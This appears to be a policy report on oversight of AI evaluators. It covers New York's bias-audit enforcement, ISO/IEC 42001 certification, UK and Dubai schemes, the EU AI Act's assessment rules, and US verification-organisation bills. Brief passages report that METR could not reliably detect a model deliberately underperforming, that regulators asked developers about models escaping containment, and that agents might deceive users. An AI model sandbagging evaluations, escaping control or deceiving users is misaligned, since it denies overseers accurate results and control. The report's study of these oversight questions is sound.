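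Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, found that the law allows proactive enforcement. Even if DCWP's power to demand private records is limited, it could have read the audits on employers' public websites more carefully.

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The added resources give the city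 more capacity to look for violations, which the department had declined to do under its previous leadership.

### Which causes the evidence supports

Few employers have published audits, and many of the published ones are uninformative. These are separate failures with partly different causes.

The employer's discretion is the best-supported explanation for why nobody can identify the missing audits. Under the rules, an outsider would have to know how much weight an employer gives to a score. The narrow scope probably also keeps the number of audits down, but the evidence for this is thinner, mainly 23 employers' replies and the auditors' opinions. If the city widened the definition but still left employers to apply it to themselves, violations would remain hard to detect. Wright and colleagues' proposal would address both problems by covering any system that turns applicants' data into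 a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use.

Weak enforcement has the most direct evidence, since two public bodies examined the same companies and reached very different results. Weak enforcement helps explain why faulty audits stayed online. It probably also contributed to the missing audits, since employers had little reason to fear a fine, but no study has measured how much. An inspector who finds no audit must still establish whether the law required one.

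The case against unaccredited auditors is plausible but less certain. Accreditation might reduce miscalculated ratios and stop employers from passing off their own staff as independent. But nobody has compared accredited with unaccredited auditors under this law, and the rules allowed several of the worst weaknesses. An accredited auditor could still have pooled several employers' records, and would still have reported a ratio of 1 for the tool whose top 20 scorers included only four people from the second group.

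## Certificates and the bodies that accredit the certifiers

New York's law lets almost anyone without a financial stake in the employer or the software work as a bias auditor. Older industries, such as food testing and financial reporting, also have oversight of the testers and auditors themselves. A similar system is developing for AI, based on certificates, which are formal statements by a third party that a product, company or person meets a standard.

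### From the standard to the certificate

The best-known AI certificate concerns how an organisation manages its AI. It depends on four steps:

1. A standards body writes the requirements. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish voluntary technical standards, issued ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.
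2. A certifier compares the organisation with those requirements. Its auditors read documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. If they find no serious gaps, the certifier issues a certificate, usually for three years, and returns at least once a year.
3. An accreditor examines the certifier. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which appeared in 2025 and adds requirements for AI, such as what the auditors must know about it.
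4. Accreditors review one another. A team from other countries' accreditors inspects each member's work, and members that pass recognise one another's accreditations.

A certificate in Dubai shows why it matters that accreditors check one another. According to Gulf News' *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification*, the British certifier BSI certified the AI management of the city's residency directorate under accreditation from the Dutch accreditor, RvA. People in Dubai would have little reason to trust RvA's judgement if other accreditors did not check it. There is another reason for an outsider to check BSI's work, which is that BSI is Britain's national standards body and helps write international standards while also selling certificates against them.

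Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN gives a more general reason in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Companies pay their certifiers, so people will always suspect the certifiers of leniency, and somebody independent of both has to confirm that the certifiers follow the rules. Accreditation makes leniency riskier for certifiers, but the companies they certify still pay them.

Certifiers can also issue certificates without accreditation, and accreditors have needed time to prepare for AI. In September 2025 the British accreditor, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for certifiers that use ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has described this as a global project under ISO/IEC 17021-1. A buyer who sees a certificate should therefore ask which accreditor, if any, has examined the certifier.

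### What the certificate covers

If a vendor of hiring software applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier would check that the vendor has a procedure for assessing bias, that a named person is responsible for it, and that staff have followed it and dealt with the problems they found. The certifier would not test the software on pairs of matched applicants. The standard sets no maximum for the gap between two groups' selection rates, so the vendor could find a gap of three percentage points, record its reasons for accepting it and still be certified. A competitor with a smaller gap but no records would fail.

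Good records are still worth having. A certifier might well have noticed, for example, that one New York employer had no record of its applicants' sex. But there is little evidence on how much good management improves AI systems' behavior, as Kim and colleagues also acknowledge.

The certificate also has a much wider evaluation boundary than Kalkar and colleagues recommend. It covers the organisation, or the departments the organisation chose to include. If the vendor replaces its language model, the certificate stays valid as long as staff handle the change properly, even though the new model may favour a different group of applicants.

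### Four checks on evaluators

ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers of management systems, not firms that test what AI does. Checking the testing firms involves several tasks that are easy to confuse.

| Check | Question | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accrediting an organisation | Can the firm do this kind of work competently and impartially? | An accreditor reads the firm's procedures, conflict-of-interest records and past reports |
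| Certifying an individual | Does the evaluator have the necessary knowledge and skill? | The evaluator passes an examination in statistics, auditing and employment law |
| Testing proficiency | Does the laboratory get the right result on a known sample? | Several firms calculate selection rates from the same file of applicants |
| Validating a method | Does the method support the conclusion that people will draw from it? | Researchers compare the calculated rates with the applicants whom employers really interviewed |

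In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories. Each laboratory commonly receives a z-score, which is the difference between its result and the accepted value, divided by the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action.

The arithmetic test in the AI safety institutes' first joint exercise resembled a proficiency test. Suppose the accepted value is the middle of the three results, 94.8%, and the tolerable spread is two percentage points. Singapore's result of 89.9% then has a z-score of (89.9 − 94.8) ÷ 2 = −2.45, which counts as a warning. The warning would have been justified, because faults in the test software had lowered the result.

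Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where test organisers can slip test cases into routine work without telling staff which ones they are. This shows whether staff are as careful in routine work as they are when they know they are being tested. The organisers would have to meet the standard ISO/IEC 17043.

### Why a competent evaluator can still be wrong

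A laboratory can do well in a proficiency test with a method that doesn't work. Suppose an organiser sends five laboratories 1,000 answers from a chatbot, 100 of which are harmful. Sixty of the harmful answers begin with a warning and then give the dangerous advice. All five laboratories use the same automated judge, which wrongly accepts such answers, as the judge in the institutes' second exercise often did.

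Each laboratory applies the method correctly and reports 40 harmful answers, or 4%, although the true rate is 10%. If the organiser uses the average result as the accepted value, every laboratory gets a perfect z-score of 0. Human experts could expose the error by labelling the answers beforehand. But even a correct count of harmful answers to test prompts might be a poor guide to how often the chatbot harms its users, and comparing laboratories can't show whether it is.

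Other fields check methods separately from the people who use them. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, where reviewers have examined the evidence behind whole techniques, and nuclear safety, where the US regulator's guidance includes comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data. For AI, they propose that universities, measurement institutes and standards bodies run validation studies and publish the materials so that others can repeat them. Evaluators would have to justify their choice of method for each question and disclose when no reliable method exists.

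Evaluators who fulfil that last duty may lose work, because clients want an answer and may prefer an evaluator who doesn't admit that nobody can yet measure the risk. An accreditor could help by treating such admissions as good practice and their omission as a fault.

### Britain: starting with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve outside evaluation: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It does not cover the certification of AI products. The government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

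The government prefers to start by certifying individuals. A firm could then show clients that it employs qualified people, and staff would have a recognised route into the work. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. The government also had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for computer security specialists.

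Even so, the roadmap treats a professional regulator as premature. Instead, a consortium would spend the first year developing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information evaluators need from their clients. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

One argument against certifying processes, such as a bias audit or a performance test, is that certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the expense. Another is that evaluation firms combine processes differently for each client. Best practice is also still changing, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it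 harder for a firm to update its methods.

For a similar reason, the government thought it was too early to accredit evaluation firms, because their work varies so much and few standards exist to judge it. It thought the most feasible step for now might be for the firms to obtain accredited certificates for their own management.

The worry about false consensus also applies to certifying individuals, because an examiner needs some agreed answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Fathom that experts need something to be assessed against. But skills such as sampling, handling uncertainty and recognising a conflict of interest change more slowly than the tests for a new kind of AI agent, so a certificate in them should stay useful for longer. This supports the government's order of priorities if the examination covers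 judgement as well as current tools. Kalkar and colleagues would test whether evaluators can recognise when evidence does not support a conclusion, and would require them to renew their certificates, as holders of a well-known privacy qualification do every two years.

A certified individual can still work for a firm that depends on pleasing its clients. The body in charge of the British plan also has an interest in its success. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional institute for computing, leads the consortium's work on professional standards. BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered and already offers its own certificates.

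### Dubai: certifying each system

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own commercial and data protection laws, went further and made certification a legal condition for some uses of AI. The rules that DIFC (2023) adopted, known as Regulation 10, apply to AI systems that process personal data. For certain high-risk uses, nobody may operate such a system or offer it commercially unless four conditions hold:

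- the Commissioner of Data Protection has set audit and certification requirements for such systems;
- the system meets them;
- people have defined or approved the purposes for which it processes personal data;
- the company that uses or runs the system has appointed an officer to oversee it.

In January 2026, more than two years after the rules appeared, Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) still described the certification requirements needed for the first condition as expected later that year. Read literally, the regulation had banned these uses until then, because nobody could meet requirements that did not exist.

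The accreditation framework followed in 2026. The Commissioner accredits private certifiers, who examine systems, rather than licensing each system. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary of the framework, lists independence, subject expertise and a transparent complaints procedure among the requirements for certifiers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared 136 provisions on evaluation and found this the most explicit system of third-party certification among them. Ninety of the provisions allowed or required self-assessment, and only thirty allowed for assessment by an independent third party.

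The Commissioner could build the framework on existing powers to accredit certifiers for data protection, so the centre did not have to create a new institution. This limits what the certificates cover, because a system that processes no personal data falls outside the regulation, however dangerous it is. It also concentrates authority in one office, which sets the requirements, accredits the certifiers and enforces the law. In Britain, by contrast, the data protection regulator approves the criteria for data protection certificates and UKAS accredits the certifiers, according to the ICO's *Certification schemes*.

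Under Regulation 10, anyone affected by a system can ask for evidence that it meets the certification requirements, which few other arrangements allow. The company may redact the evidence to protect intellectual property, but must show the Commissioner the full version on request. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool could therefore learn more than the patients and customers in Singapore's confidential pilot could.

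In June 2026 the centre proposed letting the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes, which, as Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* explains, could spare a company from certifying the same system twice. Under the proposal, where no suitable certificate exists yet, companies would have to tell users how they had built privacy into the system, and the Commissioner could ask for an impact assessment or convene a panel to review it. Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) gives 18 July as the deadline for comments.

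The centre has also obtained a certificate for itself. Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026) reported the award in November. The certificate applies to the centre's own management of AI, but not to the 8,844 companies based there or to the systems that Regulation 10 covers.

### AIUC-1: frequent tests and a link to insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is an American start-up that also offers insurance against losses caused by agents. An agent's developer can seek a certificate to reassure business customers, and the tests behind it give an insurer some information about the risk.

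Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, with AIUC-1, which adds technical tests of the AI agent that evaluators repeat every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assurance, and discloses that interest.

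The combination fills a gap in ISO/IEC 42001 because it includes tests of how the agent behaves. Quarterly tests also keep up with changes much better than New York's yearly audits. But a company that replaces the model inside its agent the day after a test could use the new version for nearly three months before the next test. Requiring a new test after every major change would fit the evaluation boundary better than a fixed schedule, though it would cost more for companies that update often.

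Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that repeatable tests for agents are very hard to design because agents can meet so many different situations. An outside auditor may have to attack the agent to look for weaknesses, or test its parts separately and judge whether the whole is probably safe. Testing more often does not help if the tests miss the important situations.

Insurance could give the evaluator a useful incentive. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss loses money by accepting weak tests. But it also earns premiums from every agent it insures, and competition for customers could push it to relax the standard, especially while claims are rare. The incentive is also limited to losses the policy covers. If an agent treats some job applicants unfairly, few of them will find out, so there may never be a claim.

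An insurer could eventually help validate AIUC-1 by comparing claims for certified agents with claims for similar uncertified ones. If the certified agents caused fewer or smaller losses, that would be better evidence for the standard than the number of companies that adopt it. The comparison would have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate. It would also need many insured agents, since serious losses are rare. techUK, a trade association for the technology industry, says that insurers already consider assurance when they decide on cover, but this is stronger evidence of demand for certificates than of their ability to predict losses.

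### Is accreditation premature?

The main obstacle to accreditation is that an accreditor would now have few agreed methods to check, and the people who most want accreditation describe this problem themselves. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system because clients cannot tell which evaluators can do the work, but he also calls the field a "Wild West" with no firm standard for how much testing is enough. Chowdhury says she has to work out with the client what counts as good performance in every project.

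Accrediting evaluators could do harm. Buyers may take the accreditor's mark as proof that the tests work, when it shows only that the evaluator follows its own procedures. Evaluators may keep using a method because it helped them gain accreditation, even after researchers find a better one. The cost could also drive out small firms and leave the market to large auditing companies, some of which understand documentation better than they understand how AI fails.

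Waiting also has drawbacks. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed that outside auditors or evaluators should assess the companies' safeguards. Desai points out that the agreement does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Kalkar and colleagues propose to recognise evaluators in stages. At first, an oversight body would check what it can already verify: technical expertise, knowledge of the field where people use the AI, and documented quality control. A small firm could meet the quality control requirement with detailed protocols and declarations of interest, without hiring a compliance department. As researchers validate evaluation methods, the body would also require evaluators to use them. California already plans to start recognising evaluators before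 such methods are settled.

The recognition would also cover only defined kinds of work. An evaluator approved to test AI tutors in classrooms could not use that approval to sell tests of hacking ability. Accreditors already accredit laboratories only for particular tests. The oversight body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order poor work to be repeated at the evaluator's expense, and withdraw recognition if serious faults continued.

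This answers much of the objection, because an accreditor doesn't need to settle how to measure fairness before it can catch an auditor who reports randomly generated scores. Buyers may still misread an early, limited approval. An accreditor could reduce that risk by stating on the certificate which methods have been validated and which have not.

It would also make sense to begin where evaluators can check their results against reliable answers. SoftServe's test of colonoscopy summaries is a good candidate because specialists had recorded the correct facts for every report. An accreditor could give several firms the same reports and see which found the errors. Nobody can yet confidently prepare such an answer sheet for an agent that might deceive its users only in rare circumstances.

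## The EU AI Act: dividing the work between companies, assessors and authorities

Most certificates for AI are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some evaluation compulsory. It divides this work among the companies that make AI, the organisations that use it, outside assessors and public authorities. For most of the uses that the Act lists as "high-risk", including hiring, the company that makes the system assesses it alone, although people often claim that every high-risk system needs an outside assessment.

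Suppose a vendor uses a large AI developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool to an employer. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" of the model and the vendor is the "provider" of the system, because each puts its product on the market under its own name. The employer is the system's "deployer". All three have duties, but none of them has to hire an outsider to check how the tool treats applicants.

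### Which systems are high-risk

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The second is that the system's use, like the ranking tool's, is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure.

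A vendor may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example if it only converts CVs to a standard format. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants by their personal data could hardly qualify. A vendor that uses the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) removed the summary of the vendor's reasons from the database entry. As in New York, the company makes the first decision about whether the law covers it, but in the EU it must keep a record that authorities can request.

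| System or model | Who evaluates it | When outsiders take part | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The vendor or an outside assessor | Always, unless the vendor fully applies official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The vendor | The Act does not require it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The manufacturer, often with an outside assessor | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
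| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | Under a voluntary code, with exceptions, or when the EU's AI Office tests a model | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### How a vendor assesses itself

The self-assessment procedure, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, has three steps:

1. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
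2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

The requirements in the second step cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, the vendor must look for bias in its data. The vendor then signs a declaration of compliance and registers the tool.

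The Act sets no maximum gap between groups of applicants and prescribes no test for finding one. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty without settling what it means technically, so companies have to work that out. One vendor could test its system by changing the names on identical CVs, another could compare selection rates between groups, and both could declare that they comply.

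Harmonised standards are supposed to narrow this freedom. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. But the standards are late, which the European Union gave as one of its main reasons for postponing the rules.

### Notified bodies

The outside assessors are called notified bodies because a national authority approves them and notifies the Commission. They matter most for biometrics and regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a vendor of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if it applies harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment can keep that option only if it applies standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk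 systems. When standards are missing, more companies therefore have to use notified bodies, which are in the early stages of being set up.

An organisation becomes a notified body in the following way:

1. It applies to the notifying authority in its own country and uses a list of codes to state which kinds of AI it wants to assess. There are separate codes for biometric systems, for each product law and for technologies such as generative AI.
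2. The authority checks its independence, expertise and procedures. Accreditation is the preferred evidence of competence.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which may object.
4. The authority keeps monitoring the body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

The association of European accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for bodies that carry out the Act's procedure for outside assessment. It chose this over the standard for certifiers of management systems because assessors also have to examine technical documentation. They therefore examine the AI system more closely than they would in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

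Notified bodies are often private firms, and the companies they assess pay them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises some systems directly. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, then under the Omnibus the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the company still pays. The Commission can take the work away if the body performs badly.

To increase the supply of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product laws use a single application where those laws provide for one. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. In the meantime, they may assess AI in the products they know if their existing approval included certain tests of independence and competence.

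Jacobs and colleagues criticised the Act's reliance on product laws because several of the procedures in those laws don't include an audit of the company's quality management. The Omnibus, published a week after their article, added an assessment of quality management for these systems. They also objected that if a product law requires no outside assessment, adding AI does not make the product high-risk, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. This is still true. For example, custom-made software that informs life-or-death medical decisions can fall outside the high-risk category. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, but the gap is clear from the wording of the law.

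### What the employer must do

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign competent people to oversee it. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months. If it finds a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and it must inform its own staff and their representatives before using the tool on them, for instance for promotions.

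None of this requires the employer to calculate or publish selection rates for each group, as New York does. The Omnibus gives employers that want to do so a clearer legal basis by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. They may do this only when other data would not be enough, and must delete the data afterwards. This could help them avoid gaps like those that made so many of New York's ratios uncertain, but the European Union states that the permission creates no duty to look for bias.

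Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the ranking tool, but an ordinary private employer would not. The council would describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what the council will do if something goes wrong. It would then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products.

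The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the impact assessments they already write under data protection law, and requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire. This should save work, but a council that uses AI to rank job applicants could still complete the questionnaire without observing whether its recruiters simply accept the top-ranked candidates.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

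The Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks.

The details are in the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories write a safety framework before release, setting out, among other things, what will trigger an evaluation. They must also divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing risk,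 owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

The Code also commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. However, a developer can do without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already gone through the Code's assessment. It can also do without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

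Both exceptions are reasonable for a field with many releases and few evaluators. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a new model is as safe as an old one, and a developer that would prefer no outside tests has little reason to search hard for a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office defines "qualified" strictly, developers will be able to say truthfully more often that nobody was available.

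The Office presented a proposal for this definition to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field of the risk, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

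The participants responded well on the whole but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office had chosen them largely for their experience in evaluating such models, so some probably work for organisations it will later score. Their knowledge is useful, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

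### The AI Office's own tests

The Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the scores discussed at the workshop would not apply to these experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets separate rules for them and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

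Under these rules, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. It can ask for the same access the developer's employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This is much more access than outside evaluators usually get. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it reported that its setup could not reliably detect a model deliberately performing badly.

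Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cited METR's experience to support the access powers but found the draft weak on independence. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. He pointed out that the EU's medicines agency excludes experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the EU's food safety agency makes experts declare interests from the previous five.

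The final rules adopt two of Uuk's suggestions. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the Commission only has to "take into account" an expert's contracts with developers over at least the past 12 months, and the rules set no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a developer. Uuk would let people move straight from developers to evaluation until August 2028 because there are so few experts.

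The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

The Office began by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models had escaped containment. It had made these requests by late November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed some of the questions.

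### What each company passes on

The model developer evaluates its model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, not for bias in hiring. The vendor therefore has to test its own tool, and it needs information from the developer to do this well.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. This information must at least cover the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its developer permits, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. It need not include the developer's evaluation results, which go to the AI Office for models with systemic risk. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to inform these companies.

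The employer has no direct right to this documentation and relies on the vendor's instructions. Suppose the developer knows that its model summarises Polish CVs less accurately than English ones but does not tell the vendor. Unless the vendor tests the tool in Polish, the instructions will contain no warning, and the employer may assume that candidates with Polish CVs rank lower because they are weaker. The employer can monitor its own results, but without a warning it may not know what to look for.

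| Party | Main duty | Evidence it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Evaluate the model for systemic risks and document it | Evaluation results to the AI Office; capabilities, limits and permitted uses to the vendor |
| Vendor | Test the ranking tool and assess it against the Act | Instructions, expected accuracy and known limits to the employer; full documentation to authorities on request |
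| Employer | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and monitor its use | Reports of risks to the vendor and authorities; notice to applicants and, on request, an explanation of the tool's role in a decision |
| National authority | Check that the vendor and employer comply | Documentation to bodies that enforce equality law |

If the model developer sold the ranking tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead of the national authority.

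A vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs. The Omnibus strengthened this rule, which now explicitly covers suppliers of AI models, and breaking it can lead to a fine. The agreement could give the vendor things that Article 53 does not guarantee, such as test results or a warning before the developer changes the model. A warning is valuable because a substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment. However, a small vendor may have little power to negotiate.

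A vendor can also complain to the AI Office about a model developer. Uuk warns that vendors may hesitate to do so because the developer could respond with higher prices or worse access, and he recommends keeping the vendor's identity confidential.

### The postponed timetable

The Omnibus moved the start of the duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and the system of outside assessment. The dates for general-purpose model developers' duties did not change.

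Vendors of many existing systems will have longer to comply. If the vendor first sells its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool until the vendor significantly changes its design. Until then, the vendor can keep selling new copies. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption avoids sudden costs, but it rewards vendors for launching early and for describing later changes as minor.

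### Self-assessment, cost and capacity

A vendor that assesses its own tool can choose a lenient test without anyone noticing, because outsiders see the full documentation only if an authority asks for it. Requiring outside assessment would reduce this risk, though New York's audits show that outside auditors working under loose rules can also produce poor evidence.

The case for self-assessment rests on cost and capacity. If every hiring tool needed assessment by a notified body today, vendors would compete for a small number of assessors who had no finished standards to apply. Vendors would also need repeat assessments, because they often replace the model inside a product and a substantial change requires a fresh assessment. Long queues would delay improvements as well as faulty products, and pressure to clear them could make assessors less careful.

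These are good reasons not to require outside assessment of hiring tools yet, but they will weaken as standards and assessors appear. Article 43(6) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

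Notified bodies will be easy to count, but finding out how well self-assessment works will require checking it. National authorities could select some hiring tools at random, have independent laboratories repeat the vendors' tests, and publish how often the results differ. This would need far fewer assessors than checking every tool.

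## American laws on independent verification organisations

In the EU, public authorities approve the outside assessors that some AI companies must use. Several American states and members of Congress favour a related arrangement, in which a government licenses or designates private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. Four states had passed laws on IVOs or similar evaluators by October 2026. Only Illinois requires AI companies to undergo an evaluation, and it has no system for designating the evaluators.

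### Private checks under public supervision

An early version of the idea reached the California Senate in March 2025 in a bill, SB 813, which called the bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs in several states, sponsored the bill. The intention is that the government decides what AI companies must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk, and private experts work out how to test for it. The experts can revise their tests as the technology changes, without waiting for a new law. Companies that pass gain customers' trust and, in some versions, protection in court. The government can remove an evaluator whose work is poor.

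The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records the arguments for and against the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts supported it, arguing that nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do, or when, which makes it hard for traditional agencies to regulate. Several advocacy groups objected that the bill gave a public power to private bodies with too little instruction on how to use it.

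The general idea is popular. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll by Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, although Fathom has an interest in that result and few respondents are likely to have known the term. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% wanted mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if this slowed AI development.

### How much protection a certificate should give

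The first version of SB 813 offered companies broad legal protection. As an example, the Senate committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee thought the protection would also discourage companies from looking for faults, since knowing about a fault could make the harm look intentional.

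The legislature reduced the protection in stages:

- In the original bill, a certificate was a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.
- Under amendments agreed in April 2025, a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but the family could overcome this with contrary evidence. The presumption did not cover the company that ran the cars.
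- In the law that passed in September 2026, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The final version is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had said courts could already do. They argued that a judge needs no special rule to consider whether a company followed good safety standards, and that the victim should still be able to win if the standards turn out to be poor.

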